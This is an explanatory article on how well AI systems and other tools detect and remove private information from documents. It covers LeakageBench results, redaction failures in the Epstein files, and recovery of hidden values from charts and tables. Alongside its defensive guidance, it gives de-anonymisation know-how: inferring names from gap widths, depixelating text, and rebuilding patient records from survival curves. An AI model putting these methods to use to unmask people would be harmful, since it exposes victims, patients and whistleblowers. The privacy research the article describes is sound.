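Training can improve the boxes greatly, at least on easy images. In *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) printed invented names, addresses, medical record numbers and other details onto photographs and medical images, then trained the model Kosmos-2.5 to return boxes for the kinds of information requested in a prompt. On test images made in the same way, its F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms into a number between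 0 and 1, was about 0.90 or higher for every kind of information. The boxes overlapped the true ones by 86% or more on average. Presidio, which uses OCR, had an overlap below 2% in all but one comparison.

These images had only four to ten pieces of added text each, in type between 3% and 9% of the size of the image. On a page 1,568 pixels tall, that would be roughly 47 to 141 pixels, far larger than the print on an invoice. All of the added text was private information, whereas an invoice or letter mixes private information with ordinary words and numbers. The results of Chen and colleagues are encouraging for a scan with a patient's details stamped in the corner, but they are little evidence of how well the method would work on a crowded form.

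### The LeakageBench test

LeakageBench, published in September 2026, uses 500 page images from 291 real business documents. The pages include 229 invoices, 90 emails and 62 letters. Of the 500 pages, 113 are from an archive of industry documents, 222 are advertising forms filed with the US Federal Communications Commission, and 165 are free-form pages from the agency's public files.

Two of the researchers drew tight boxes by hand around all 11,954 items. These included 3,779 direct identifiers, 536 linkage keys and 7,400 contextual identifiers, 6,490 of which were dates. The other 239 items were mainly advertising reference codes, along with 52 signatures. When each researcher re-annotated a sample of the other's pages, they agreed almost perfectly.

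The direct identifiers and linkage keys total 4,315 critical items, or 8.63 per page on average. The advertising forms have about 4 per page and the free-form pages about 13. Some critical items are less dangerous than others. For example, an invoice number from a deal between an advertiser and a television station may lead to a company rather than a person. Signatures don't count as critical, even though they can clearly identify someone.

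The researchers tested nine OCR pipelines and five vision configurations, without training any of them on these pages. Presidio used Tesseract, Google's DLP service used its own OCR, and the other seven pipelines used Amazon's Textract. In one of the vision configurations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could use a tool called Code Interpreter to crop and enlarge parts of the page before answering.

To decide whether a predicted box matches a hand-drawn one, the researchers divided the area that both boxes share by the total area that they cover between them. This score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

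$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}$$

Scores range from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. In the main results, a predicted box must score at least 0.75 to count as a match, and it can match only one item.

Localization F1 measures how well the system's boxes match the true items, whatever type the system assigned. On a page with 10 true items, a system that draws 8 boxes and matches 4 items has an F1 of (2 × 4) / (10 + 8) = 0.44. The researchers averaged the per-page scores. Critical page-level leakage is the share of pages, among those with critical items, on which the system missed at least one critical item. For this measure, a match must also have the right type.

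| System | Localization F1 at 0.75 | Critical leakage at 0.75 | Critical leakage at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.137 | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Presidio with Textract and a stronger detector | 0.248 | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| GLiNER-base | 0.216 | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| GLiNER-multi-PII | 0.245 | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| NVIDIA GLiNER PII | 0.288 | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| GLiNER2 | 0.156 | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| Amazon Comprehend PII | 0.304 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
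| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.164 | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Google DLP | 0.076 | 100% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.073 | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.012 | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.044 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.090 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with Code Interpreter | 0.249 | 96.8% | 77.5% |

Amazon Comprehend PII has the best localization F1, 0.304. It and GPT-5.5 using Code Interpreter share the lowest critical leakage, failing on 96.8% of pages. Dropping the requirement for the right type helps only slightly, and leakage still ranges from 94.5% to 100%.

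GPT-5.5 is the newest model in the test, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so these results may understate what current models can do. GPT-5.5 had twice the localization F1 of GPT-5.4, and adding Code Interpreter almost tripled that score. LeakageBench also covers only American documents and leaves out medical records and heavily handwritten pages, which a clinic would care about most.

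### Why the systems failed

Some systems had no label for some of the information they were supposed to find. Presidio and Amazon Comprehend, as configured for the test, could report only 5 of the 24 types and no linkage keys, so they would have missed the clinic's policy number. A clinic that knows what its insurers' policy numbers look like can add a pattern for them, but having the right labels doesn't guarantee that a system will find the information. The three GLiNER systems that had labels for every type still leaked on about 97% of pages with linkage keys.

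OCR caused another part of the losses. Textract failed to recover 623 of the 4,280 critical values checked (14.6%), and Tesseract failed to recover 765 (17.9%). A detector may still catch some of these values, because the OCR text closely resembled the right value in 262 of Textract's failures and 350 of Tesseract's. For example, it may recognize "Srnith" as a name and cover it. A line that OCR skips altogether is a more serious problem, because the detector has no text to search.

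The two open-weight vision models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B, returned output in a usable format for only 67% and 54% of pages, respectively. On the other pages, their boxes could not be compared with the true ones. The GPT models did not have this problem.

For most systems, though, the largest category was boxes that overlapped the right text but had an IoU score below 0.75. This was true of seven of the nine OCR pipelines, Qwen3-VL-32B and all three GPT configurations. The effect on privacy depends on whether these boxes were too small or too large, which the score doesn't show.

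### What the 96.8% measures

Take a name that is 100 pixels wide and 20 pixels high, with an area of 2,000. A system draws a box of 110 by 28 pixels that covers the whole name with a little room to spare. The name is completely hidden, but the score is

$$\frac{100\times 20}{110\times 28}=\frac{2000}{3080}\approx 0.65$$

LeakageBench counts this as a leak. If the box instead has the right height but covers only the first 76 pixels of the name, its score is 1,520 / 2,000 = 0.76, which counts as safe even though almost a quarter of the name is still visible. The same gap on a ten-digit policy number could expose the last two digits.

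For a name of this size, a margin of just three pixels on every side gives a score of 0.73, which counts as a leak. But anyone redacting a real page would want this margin, because it protects against small errors in the position of the box.

Matching one box to one item causes similar problems. If a system covers a three-line address with one box per line, and the researchers drew a single box around the whole address, each line scores about a third and the address counts as exposed. Under the same rule, a completely black page would have a leakage of 100%.

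The measure still has some use, because the prompt asked the vision models for tight boxes, and a system that blacks out half of every page to hide one name is a bad redaction tool. But the 96.8% includes both boxes that leave text readable and boxes that are merely loose, so it isn't the share of pages on which a reader could still see a critical item, which could be higher or lower.

Lowering the threshold to 0.50 doesn't separate the two either. The best result drops to 77.5%, but a box that covers only half of a name then passes.

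The error analysis offers a better clue. It divides the failures into categories by percentage, and multiplying these out shows roughly what happened to the 4,315 critical items when their type is ignored:

| System | Matched at 0.75 | Overlapping box, but below 0.75 | No overlapping box, or text lost in OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend PII | 1,797 | 1,412 | 1,082 |
| GPT-5.4 | 255 | 3,390 | 670 |
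| GPT-5.5 | 528 | 3,639 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 with Code Interpreter | 1,766 | 2,521 | 23 |

(Up to 24 items per row fit none of the columns.)

The two systems that tied at 96.8% missed very different numbers of items. Amazon Comprehend had no box at all for about 575 items, and OCR lost the text of about 507 more. GPT-5.5 with Code Interpreter had no overlapping box for only about 23. Even if each of those 23 were on a different page, they would affect fewer than 5% of the 500 pages.

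That is the most favorable reading, because an overlap can be a sliver at the edge of a name or come from a box meant for the word next to it. Still, GPT-5.5 seems to have been much worse at placing its boxes than at identifying what was private, and placement is probably the easier problem to fix. Software could take each rough box from the vision model, find every OCR word it touches, and cover those words completely with a small margin. LeakageBench didn't test this combination, which would still need another way to handle words that OCR can't detect.

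A more direct measure would be coverage, the share of the text's area that lies under any of the masks. In the example, the large box covers 100% of the text and the short one 76%. A tester could report separately how much harmless text the masks hide. Coverage doesn't show whether a few uncovered pixels at the end of a digit are enough to reveal it, but it would rank the two boxes in the right order.

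Whichever measure is better, LeakageBench gives the clinic no grounds for sending out pages that one of these systems has redacted and nobody has checked. But we can't conclude from the number alone that GPT-5.5's pages would have leaked as much as Amazon Comprehend's.

### How good a detector has to be

A page is unsafe even if a detector misses only one critical item, so it needs to find a very high share of the items, which is called its recall. If the detector finds each item with probability *r*, and a page has *n* of them, the chance that it finds them all is

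$$P(\text{clean page})=r^{\,n}$$

With LeakageBench's average of 8.63 critical items per page, this gives:

| Recall | Clean pages |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 64% |
| 99% | about 92% |
| 99.88% | about 99% |

A detector that finds 95% of critical items would still leave something exposed on more than a third of the pages. To leave nothing exposed on 99% of pages, it could miss only about one item in 860. Longer files require even higher recall, since at 99% recall only about 42% of ten-page files would be completely clean.

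The formula assumes that every page has the average number of items, that all items are equally hard to find, and that one miss has no effect on the chance of another. None of these assumptions is quite true. For example, the free-form pages have about three times as many critical items as the advertising forms, so a detector with 95% recall on both would find every critical item on about 51% of the free-form pages and 81% of the forms.

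Misses also tend to come in groups. If a page is crooked or faint, OCR may lose most of its items, and a detector that doesn't recognize an unusual surname will probably miss it every time. For the same recall, grouped misses leave more pages clean, because several fall on one page. If pages have equal numbers of items and the detector finds either everything on a page or nothing, 95% recall leaves 95% of pages clean. In the worst case, no page has more than one miss and about 57% of pages are clean, which is fairly close to the 64% in the table.

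In LeakageBench's own results, GPT-5.5 with Code Interpreter missed about 66% of the critical items on an average page under the strict scoring rule. At that recall of 34%, the formula predicts about one clean page in 10,000, but the actual figure was about 3 in 100. Pages with only one or two critical items are much easier to get completely right.

The clinic can raise its recall without a better detector. Once the software has found "Ruiz" in one place, it can search the rest of the file for the same word and for likely OCR misreadings of it. It can also run two different detectors and cover whatever either finds. If each had 95% recall and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 99.75% of the items and leave about 98% of pages clean. But two pipelines that use the same OCR engine will both miss the lines it can't read, so it makes more sense to pair an OCR pipeline with a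 vision model.

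## Removing text so that it cannot be recovered

Once a detector or a person has marked a name, there are five common ways to remove it from the page. The results can look the same on screen, but each method leaves different traces in the file.

| Method | What survives | How a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a box over the text | Every character, still in the text layer | Select the whole page, copy it and paste it into a plain document |
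| Deleting the text object | The width of the gap, and sometimes tiny shifts in nearby letters | Extract the text, then measure the gap against a list of likely names |
| Blurring or pixelating | Shades that depend on the hidden letters | Zoom in and look for more than one color in the covered area |
| Painting solid boxes and flattening the page to an image | The approximate width of the gap | Confirm that each box is a single color and that no old text layer remains |
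| Replacing the text with a fixed-length label | The surrounding words | Confirm that the label always has the same width and that the text after it has moved |

For most drawn boxes, copying and pasting the text underneath shows within seconds that it is still there. A reviewer also needs to search the finished file for the redacted name, because documents repeat names. In *Real Redaction vs Black Boxes*, the toolmaker findutils built a test letter with a secret name on page 1, in a reference line on page 2, and in the file's title. Redacting only the name on page 1 would leave the other two in the file.

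Software can search large collections for text left under drawn boxes. Bland and colleagues wrote a program called Edact-Ray that finds filled rectangles and then checks the area around each stored letter. If every pixel there has the same color, the letter is in the file but hidden on the page. In an archive of about 10 million US court documents, the program found 6,541 names still stored under boxes in 710 documents.

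Blurring and pixelating fail because the altered image still depends on the original letters. Pixelation, for example, replaces each block of the image with its average color. If black ink covers 30% of a white block, the average brightness is about 179 out of 255. If ink covers 45%, it is about 140. Someone who knows the font can compare these shades with the ones that likely words would produce. Bland and colleagues cite earlier work by Hill and others that recovered text from both pixelated and blurred images. A solid black box avoids this problem because its pixels have the value 0 regardless of the text underneath.

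### The Epstein files

In December 2025 the US Department of Justice began publishing its records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier charged with recruiting minors for sex. The law that ordered the release allowed the department to hide victims' personal information. The first release, on December 19, contained 4,085 PDFs in seven datasets.

Within days, people online were recovering blacked-out text by copying it into another program. The Washington Examiner did so too, as it reports in *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*. The article names one affected document, an exhibit from the US Virgin Islands' civil case against two executors of Epstein's estate, and suggests that officials drew black boxes instead of using Adobe Acrobat's redaction tool.

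Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, an article for the PDF Association, agrees that such files exist but found that they were not part of the seven datasets, whose pages all have serial numbers beginning with "EFTA". The reports that Wyatt traced were about court exhibits that the department had published earlier, one of which appears to be the exhibit that the Washington Examiner tested. One widely used news picture showed a page from the datasets, but Wyatt found no hidden text in that file. The department had turned the pages into images and painted the boxes into the pixels.

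Wyatt has the better evidence about which files were faulty, since anyone can check a page for the serial number. The claim that all seven datasets were correctly redacted is harder to support, because Wyatt examined the redactions in only a small random sample. If 1% of the files had been faulty, a sample of 50 would have missed all of them about 60% of the time. An automated search of every file for boxes over stored text would be a stronger check.

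Wyatt did find several leftovers:

- Some files contained a hidden record naming the software that had processed them. A later revision no longer pointed to this record, so ordinary PDF programs didn't show it.
- More than 3,600 files contained the same programmer's comment, a line of code that PDF viewers ignore. Wyatt did not establish what it meant.
- One file, a single page reading "No Images Produced", still had its title, author, subject and keywords.
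- The OCR text was often garbled, so running better OCR on the same pages might turn up visible words that a search would currently miss.

None of these reveals a redacted name, but a process that leaves an unknown comment in thousands of files could also leave more harmful information. The department did take care with photographs, converting them from JPEG, which can store the camera's serial number and location, into plain low-resolution images.

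Two programs that Wyatt used to list the files' properties also gave different PDF versions for thousands of files, because one program ignored later revisions. This is another reason to run more than one program.

### What went wrong in the later releases

The largest dataset followed on January 30, 2026. Three days later, a department lawyer told a court that "human or technical error" had helped expose victims' personal information. *Epstein files* (2026), an investigation by the German broadcaster DW, found dozens of files that still exposed names, faces or email addresses six months after the release. In one transcript, the department had removed a survivor's name everywhere except on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her for her testimony.

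A perfect removal tool would not have helped there, because nobody had marked the name. The US Department of Justice's instructions to reviewers, *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), show one way this could happen. The review software highlighted names from a confidential list of victims, but it could not do so in images or Excel files and could miss misspellings, so reviewers had to find those names by eye.

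Reviewers also had to recognize information that didn't look like words. NeoSmart's *Recreating uncensored Epstein PDFs from raw encoded attachments* describes an email in which someone had hidden parts of the message but left its attachment as 76 pages of apparently meaningless characters. These were the attachment in the encoding that email systems use, and readers reconstructed the file, an invitation to a benefit, within days. According to Security Magazine, only some files contained such code. A reviewer who can't explain a long block of characters should remove it or find out what it is.

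Removing a file after release is a poor remedy. DW found that more than 500,000 files had disappeared from the department's website by mid-February, but a volunteer archive had already copied them. The department's inspector general announced an audit in April, and the Republican-led House Oversight Committee condemned the release in November, according to AP's *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

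### How layout gives away a deleted word

Even a correctly deleted name leaves a gap. Some pages in the first Epstein datasets use Courier, a font in which every character has the same width. Wyatt points out that a reader can count the missing characters by comparing the gap with the lines above and below.

In a font with varying letter widths, the gap reveals more. Suppose a redacted letter from the clinic mentions a doctor, and the clinic's four doctors are called Jones, Clark, Smith and Brown. Adding up the widths that Bland and colleagues list for Times New Roman gives:

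| Name | Widths of the letters | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | 797 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 909 + 797 | 4,551 |
| Clark | 1,366 + 569 + 909 + 683 + 1,024 | 4,551 |
| Smith | 1,139 + 1,593 + 569 + 569 + 1,024 | 4,894 |
| Brown | 1,366 + 683 + 1,024 + 1,479 + 1,024 | 5,576 |

A gap of 4,551 units rules out Smith and Brown and leaves Jones and Clark. A gap of 4,894 or 5,576 identifies the doctor. In Courier, the gap would not rule out any of them, because all four names have five letters.

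Redaction tools preserve this clue because they are designed to leave the rest of the page undisturbed. Nine of the 11 tools that Bland and colleagues examined removed the letters but kept the following text where it was, often by inserting a blank space exactly as wide as the deleted word. Opentext Brava replaced each deleted character with a separate space, which also revealed the number of characters. Adobe Acrobat leaked less when the user saved the redacted file immediately than when they saved it later. The other two tools left the full text under the box, but their developers have since fixed them.

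Microsoft Word can add a second clue to the deleted text. Its internal letter widths differ slightly from those of the font in the PDF. When Word saves a PDF, it adds up these differences from left to right along each line, and once the total passes a small threshold, it shifts a letter to correct the error. The shifts after a name therefore depend partly on the letters in the name, and they remain when a redaction tool later deletes the name. Jones and Clark leave the same gap, but a reader might be able to tell which was deleted by measuring the shifts later in the line, even though each is too small to see.

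Bland and colleagues measure the leak in bits. One bit of information halves the number of candidates, so 13 bits can narrow about 8,000 people down to one. That is roughly what a typical Word document leaked about a surname. The amount depends on the font and the program, as their simulations with 151,671 American surnames in 10-point type show:

| Font and program | Bits leaked, out of 17.2 | Chance of guessing the surname |
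|---|---|---|
| Courier | 2.9 | Under 1% |
| Times New Roman, no nudges | 8.2 | Under 1% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 12.4 | 11% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 14.8 | 33% |

These figures treat all surnames as equally likely. If the guesser also knows how common each name is, the chance rises to 59% for Times New Roman from Word and 81% for Calibri.

Names were harder to recover from real documents. For 711 redacted names in records released under the US Freedom of Information Act, a search through about 15 billion combinations of first and last names produced a single match only three times. The median result was 494 possible names. Bland and colleagues describe the method as a way to rule names out rather than to recover the redacted text. But most people trying to identify a clinic's patient or a company's whistleblower would start with far fewer candidates, perhaps a list of 20.

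Software can also use the width of a gap together with the surrounding words to guess the missing text. *DocRevive* (2026) describes a system for restoring damaged documents that uses the gap's width and the usual number of characters per pixel when it prompts a language model for the missing text. The system was not designed to undo redactions, but the same method could be tried on a redacted name, which also leaves a gap with words around it.

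The width of the gap left by a redaction reveals less about numbers than about words. Digits nearly always have equal widths, so the gap left by an insurance policy number reveals little more than how many digits it had.

### Why flattening helps without closing the leak

Flattening a page to an image removes the stored characters and blurs the exact positions of the letters that remain. To estimate how much this helps, Bland and colleagues took ten names from court documents and replaced each with 235,560 others. In the original PDFs, the names produced 2,017 different gap widths on average, or about 11 bits of information. Rounding the widths to the nearest pixel at 300 dots per inch left 252, or about 8 bits:

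$$\log_2 2017\approx 11.0\qquad\qquad \log_2 252\approx 8.0$$

With 252 widths for 235,560 names, an average of about 935 names share each width. This protects a name fairly well if the reader has only a national list, but much less well if the candidates are the clinic's doctors. In 12-point Times New Roman at 300 dots per inch, Jones and Clark are each about 111 pixels wide, Smith about 119 and Brown about 136. Even at 96 dots per inch, the resolution of the Epstein page images, Jones and Clark are about 36 pixels wide, Smith about 38 and Brown about 44.

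The true leak may be larger than 8 bits, as Bland and colleagues acknowledge. Software often draws the edges of letters with gray pixels, and their shade can show where the edge falls within a pixel. Simple rounding ignores this information.

Flattening also makes a document harder to search and removes the text that screen readers need. Running OCR on the image after the boxes are in place restores most of that text.

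### Replacing the name and moving the text

The clue disappears if the gap has the same width for every name. To achieve this, the clerk opens the original letter in the word processor, replaces the doctor's name with a label such as NAME, and exports a new PDF. In Times New Roman the label measures

$$1479+1479+1821+1251=6030 \text{ units}$$

The word processor then lays out the line again, so the next word starts after the same 6,030 units whether the doctor was Jones, Clark, Smith or Brown. The line breaks and Word's nudges also depend on the label instead of the name.

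A redaction tool must move the text that follows a removed name, because the position of that text can reveal the name's width. If the tool prints NAME over the gap but leaves the rest of the line in place, the next word will still start 4,551 units along for Jones and 5,576 for Brown. A single label should replace the whole name, since a separate label for each word would show whether a person has one surname or two.

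The US National Security Agency recommends changing the original Word document in this way, and Bland and colleagues consider it probably the only perfectly secure protection against leaks from the layout. Readers may still be able to infer the removed text from the rest of the sentence, so hiding some names requires removing more of the surrounding text.

Some organizations can't use this method. A court may not allow changes to a document beyond the redaction, and a scan has no original to edit. Bland and colleagues suggest then redacting the entire line, or at least enough neighboring words that a language model can't guess them. Where small changes to spacing are acceptable, software can instead round every gap up to a multiple of a fixed step. With steps of 2,000 units, each of the four doctors' names would leave a gap of 6,000.

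### Hiding text inside the model

A clinic might prefer to leave the file unchanged and mask the private parts inside the model. Young (2025), in *Vision Token Masking Alone Cannot Prevent PHI Leakage in Medical Document OCR*, tested this with DeepSeek-OCR, a vision model that transcribes documents. The test used 100 invented medical bills, each with seven types of identifier in known positions. As the model processed each bill, Young's code replaced the vectors for those positions with filler. Young then checked whether the transcript still contained the exact identifiers.

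Young tried seven strategies, which masked different stages of the visual encoder, the link to the language model, or several stages at once. Six of them kept patients' names, birth dates and addresses out of every transcript but removed none of the medical record numbers, Social Security numbers, email addresses or account numbers. The study's main figure of 42.9% reflects the removal of these three of the seven types of identifier. The remaining strategy masked so much that the output became garbled, and it removed only 14.3%.

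Young's conclusion that the language model worked out the missing numbers from context is hard to believe. A model can infer from context that a Social Security number comes next and that it has nine digits, but not which digits. Even if the first three were always the same, the other six would leave a million possibilities, and the model printed the right number every time. It could not try several answers, because Young had set it to choose the most likely next token at every step. It is also unlikely to have memorized the numbers, because a simulator generated them.

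The numbers almost certainly came from the image, by a route that the masks did not cover. DeepSeek-OCR has two visual encoders, and several of the strategies masked only one. It also cuts large pages into tiles, so a mask on one tile may leave the same bill readable in another. The masks may also have been misaligned with the image. The paper describes a grid of 40 by 40 patches, each 16 pixels wide, on a tile of 1,024 pixels, but 40 such patches cover only 640 pixels.

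One strategy masked 99% of the visual tokens at the link between the encoders and the language model, yet the model still produced a transcript of normal length, about 2,000 characters, with all four kinds of number in it. It could not have done this if the masking had really removed 99% of the page.

There are doubts about the successes too. Young counted an identifier as removed if the exact string was missing from the transcript, so an address with a different line break would have counted too. A simple control, painting over the numbers in the picture before the model receives it, could settle much of this. If the numbers then vanished from the transcript, they must have come from the picture.

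Young estimates that adding a text filter after the model would raise the total to 88.6%, but nobody measured this. It assumes that the filter would catch 80% of what remained:

$$42.9\%+0.80\times 57.1\%\approx 88.6\%$$

That would still leave 0.8 identifiers on the average bill. If an outside company runs the model, even a perfect mask comes too late, because the company has already received the whole page.

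### Answers from memory

A model can sometimes recall a deleted answer from its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (2024), researchers took page images that the document models Donut, Pix2Struct and PaLI-3 had been trained on, deleted the answers, and asked the models questions about the pages. The models still gave some of the right answers, including personal information that had appeared only once in training.

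A model might correctly guess the country on an American tax form it has never seen. *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* therefore distinguishes between answers a model could work out from general knowledge and answers it must have memorized, and finds both. It also proposes a countermeasure that prevented the extraction of personal information in its tests. The three models it tested are old, so the results don't show how often current models memorize answers.

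The clinic's main risk comes from training. If it trains a model on its old invoices, the model may still repeat a patient's name after the clinic covers that name on the invoice, so the clinic has to remove the names before training starts. A model can't have memorized the policy number on a new invoice that it wasn't trained on.

Memorization also complicates testing. If a model correctly names the patient on a redacted page, the redaction may have failed, or the model may have learned the name elsewhere. A reviewer has to examine the pixels and the stored text to find out which.

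### Where removal belongs

It is safest to remove text from the source document before the clinic exports it, sends it to a model or uses it for training. In a scan, it is safest to remove text from the page image before running OCR, because OCR creates a new copy of everything it can read. Bland and colleagues' attacks on stored letter positions work on documents that were redacted after scanning and OCR. They fail if the redaction came first, although the image still shows the width of the gap.

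In the clinic's file, the clerk can edit the letter on page 1 in the word processor, replacing the patient's name with a label. For the scanned invoice on page 2, the clerk needs to paint solid boxes into the image. Nothing follows the address on its lines, so the clerk can extend the box to the edge of the address field to hide where each line ended. Software can then draw both pages as new images, run OCR on them if the model needs text, and build a new PDF from the results, since saving over the old PDF could keep earlier revisions.

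The reviewer should check this new PDF, since a later step can undo a redaction that looked correct in the working copy. The clinic keeps the untouched original in its records, because painting over its only copy of an invoice would remove the record of whom to bill. The *Checklist* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, requires organizations to maintain the integrity of their records as well as to use secure redaction techniques.

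## Protecting values shown in charts, tables and maps

If a clerk deletes every number printed on a bar chart, a reader can still work out the values from the heights of the bars and two known points on the axis.

Suppose the zero line of a pay chart lies at pixel row 400, counting down from the top of the image, and the $100,000 line lies at row 100. The 300 rows between them represent $100,000, so each row is worth about $333. A bar that ends at row 211 therefore shows

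$$\frac{400-211}{400-100}\times 100{,}000=63{,}000$$

Rounding the end of the bar to the nearest row of pixels throws the pay estimate off by at most about $167. Shrinking the image to half its size doubles that error to about $333, but few people would consider their pay private if a stranger could estimate it that closely.

Deleting the axis as well removes the scale but keeps the proportions. On page 3 of the clinic's file, a reader could work out four of the salaries from the fifth because the bars started from zero. If the bars had started from an unknown amount, the reader would have needed to know two salaries.

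### How accurately models read unlabeled charts

A person can measure a chart's values by counting pixel rows in an image editor, but a vision model usually estimates them directly, which is less precise. In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) drew 50 charts with and without printed numbers and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to fill in the data table for each version. The average error was 1.3% with the numbers and 7.2% without them. On a salary of $63,000, an error of 7.2% is about $4,500, so the model could still estimate the pay fairly well after the numbers were deleted.

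Three larger benchmarks from 2026 also use charts without printed values. ExChart-Bench (He and colleagues, 2026) consists mostly of computer-drawn charts. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (Berkane, Wang and Majumder, 2026) uses crowded charts drawn from World Bank data. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses real figures from biology preprints, with correct answers calculated from the scientists' released data.

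| Benchmark | Size | Scoring | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExChart-Bench | 3,600 charts, 744 of them real | Average error, as a share of the largest value in the chart (lower is better) | GLM-4.5V 5.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.7%, GPT-4.1 7.5% |
| WB-ChartExtract | 1,000 charts | 0 to 100 for the whole table; a value more than 10% off earns nothing | Gemini 2.5 Pro 87.8, Claude Opus 4.6 61.0, GPT-5.1 51.3 |
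| PlotGround-1k | 1,119 questions on figures from 1,066 preprints | Share of answers within 5% of the true value, then within 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol 87.5% and 73.8%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 81.2% and 65.7%, Claude Opus 5 77.1% and 60.2% |

The scores aren't comparable across rows. WB-ChartExtract penalizes a model for every point it misses on charts with several overlapping series, while PlotGround tests a single value, using the clearest target in each panel. PlotGround also dropped questions where an AI agent's reading was at least 15% off. This filter was meant to catch figures matched to the wrong data, but it may also have removed some charts that are hard to read.

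In PlotGround, one bar had a value of 4.99 and visibly passed the last labeled line on the axis, which was 4, but eight of the 16 models answered exactly 4. Models also did poorly on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so a small error in position produces a large error in the value. One model answered 300 for a point at 252.59, an error of about 19%.

These errors give the clinic little protection, because an answer that a benchmark marks wrong can still disclose a great deal. A model that reads a salary of $63,000 as $67,000 fails PlotGround's 5% test, but a colleague who saw that answer would still know roughly what the person earns. Asking repeatedly can also reduce the error. Berkane and colleagues asked the same model up to 20 times and took the median of each value, which raised the score of Seed 1.6 Flash from 35.1 to 43.2. A small model that He and colleagues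 trained specifically to read charts had an average error of under 1% on scatter plots.

People also misread charts. *PlotPick* (2026) cites a study in which two people used a digitizing program on figures from medical trials and matched the trial authors' data 75% and 73% of the time. In *ParseBench*, a benchmark of business documents, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026) allow a 1% error on unlabeled charts because they consider an exact reading virtually impossible. But a reading rarely has to be exact to reveal private information.

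### Hidden cells that come back by subtraction

Readers can use a table's totals to work out a deleted number exactly. Suppose a medical group publishes the fees its doctors earned at two branches. The North branch has only one dermatologist, so the group hides that doctor's fees.

| Branch | General practice | Pediatrics | Cardiology | Dermatology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 70 | 60 | hidden | 250 |
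| South | 50 | 90 | 40 | 20 | 200 |
| Both | 130 | 160 | 100 | 60 | 450 |

A reader needs only one subtraction to recover it:

$$250-80-70-60=40$$

If the group also hides North's cardiology figure, the row shows only that the two hidden cells add up to 100. A reader can still subtract South's 40 from the cardiology column's total of 100 to get North's 60, then subtract that from the row total to get the dermatologist's 40. To protect that one figure, the group therefore has to hide three others, including South's figures for both cardiology and dermatology. With all four cells hidden, the dermatologist's fees could be anything from 0 to 60.

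Charts can undo this work. If the same document has a bar chart of North's fees by specialty, the height of the last bar shows the 40. Deleting one slice's label from a pie chart doesn't hide its value, because a reader can subtract the other percentages from 100% without measuring any angles.

Two releases can also give away a number that neither contains. The average pay of the clinic's five staff is $66,000. Suppose one of them leaves and next year's document gives an average of $67,500 for the remaining four, whose pay hasn't changed. The person who left earned

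$$5\times 66{,}000-4\times 67{,}500=60{,}000$$

Statistics Denmark's *SDC Output checking*, a set of training slides, warns of the same problem when two regressions differ by a single person. Someone who checks only the latest document will miss it.

### Rebuilding patient records from survival curves

Readers can rebuild a list of individual records from a Kaplan–Meier curve, a chart that medical journals regularly print. It shows the share of patients in a trial who are still alive, or still free of disease, as time passes. The curve starts at 100% and steps down whenever someone dies. Patients who drop out, or who are still alive when the study ends, are "censored", meaning they are no longer counted after that point but cause no step. Below the curve, most journals print the "number at risk", which is the number of patients still under observation, at regular intervals.

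Each step gives a number of deaths. If *Y* patients are at risk just before a step, and the curve falls from $S_{\text{before}}$ to $S_{\text{after}}$, the number of deaths is

$$d=Y\left(1-\frac{S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

With 80 patients at risk and a drop from 0.800 to 0.780, that is 80 × 0.025 = 2 deaths.

The harder part is working out when patients dropped out, because dropouts reduce the number at risk, *Y*, without leaving a step in the curve. Suppose 100 patients are at risk at the start and 80 after six months, when the curve stands at 90%. If nobody had dropped out, 90 would remain, so roughly 10 died and 10 left. Guyot and others published the standard method in 2012. *Pseudo-IPD Reconstruction from Published Kaplan-Meier Curves under Unidentified Within-Interval Censoring* (Tai, Wang and Wells, 2026) explains that this method spreads the dropouts about evenly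 over the interval and calculates the deaths at each step in turn. It then adjusts the number of dropouts until the calculated number at risk at six months matches the reported 80.

The even spread is only an assumption. If the ten dropouts left during an interval with five steps, Tai and colleagues' formula gives

$$\binom{10+5}{5}=3003$$

ways to distribute them among the steps, and the published figures don't determine which is right. The rebuilt list is therefore one of many that fit the chart about equally well.

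Until recently, someone had to trace the curve by hand. *KM-GPT* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole job by combining OCR, GPT-5 and a version of Guyot's method. It processed 538 of 540 simulated charts and read every axis and number at risk correctly on those 538. The rebuilt survival probabilities were typically within half a percentage point of the true values. For one published breast cancer trial, it gave median survival times of 22.9 and 19.5 months for the two groups, compared with 22.9 and 19.4 in the original report.

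*StochIKM* (Ke, Song and colleagues, 2026) also uses GPT-5 to read the chart, but produces up to 50 possible datasets instead of one. The main table covers 97 groups of patients from published cancer trials, although the abstract says 79. The method matched the printed numbers at risk in all 97, compared with 44 for an older program given the same traced curves. It also came within a month of the published median survival every time. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the method rejects datasets that don't fit the published median, and the comparison then uses the closest match among those left. The original patient records were not available for checking.

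### What a rebuilt record says about a person

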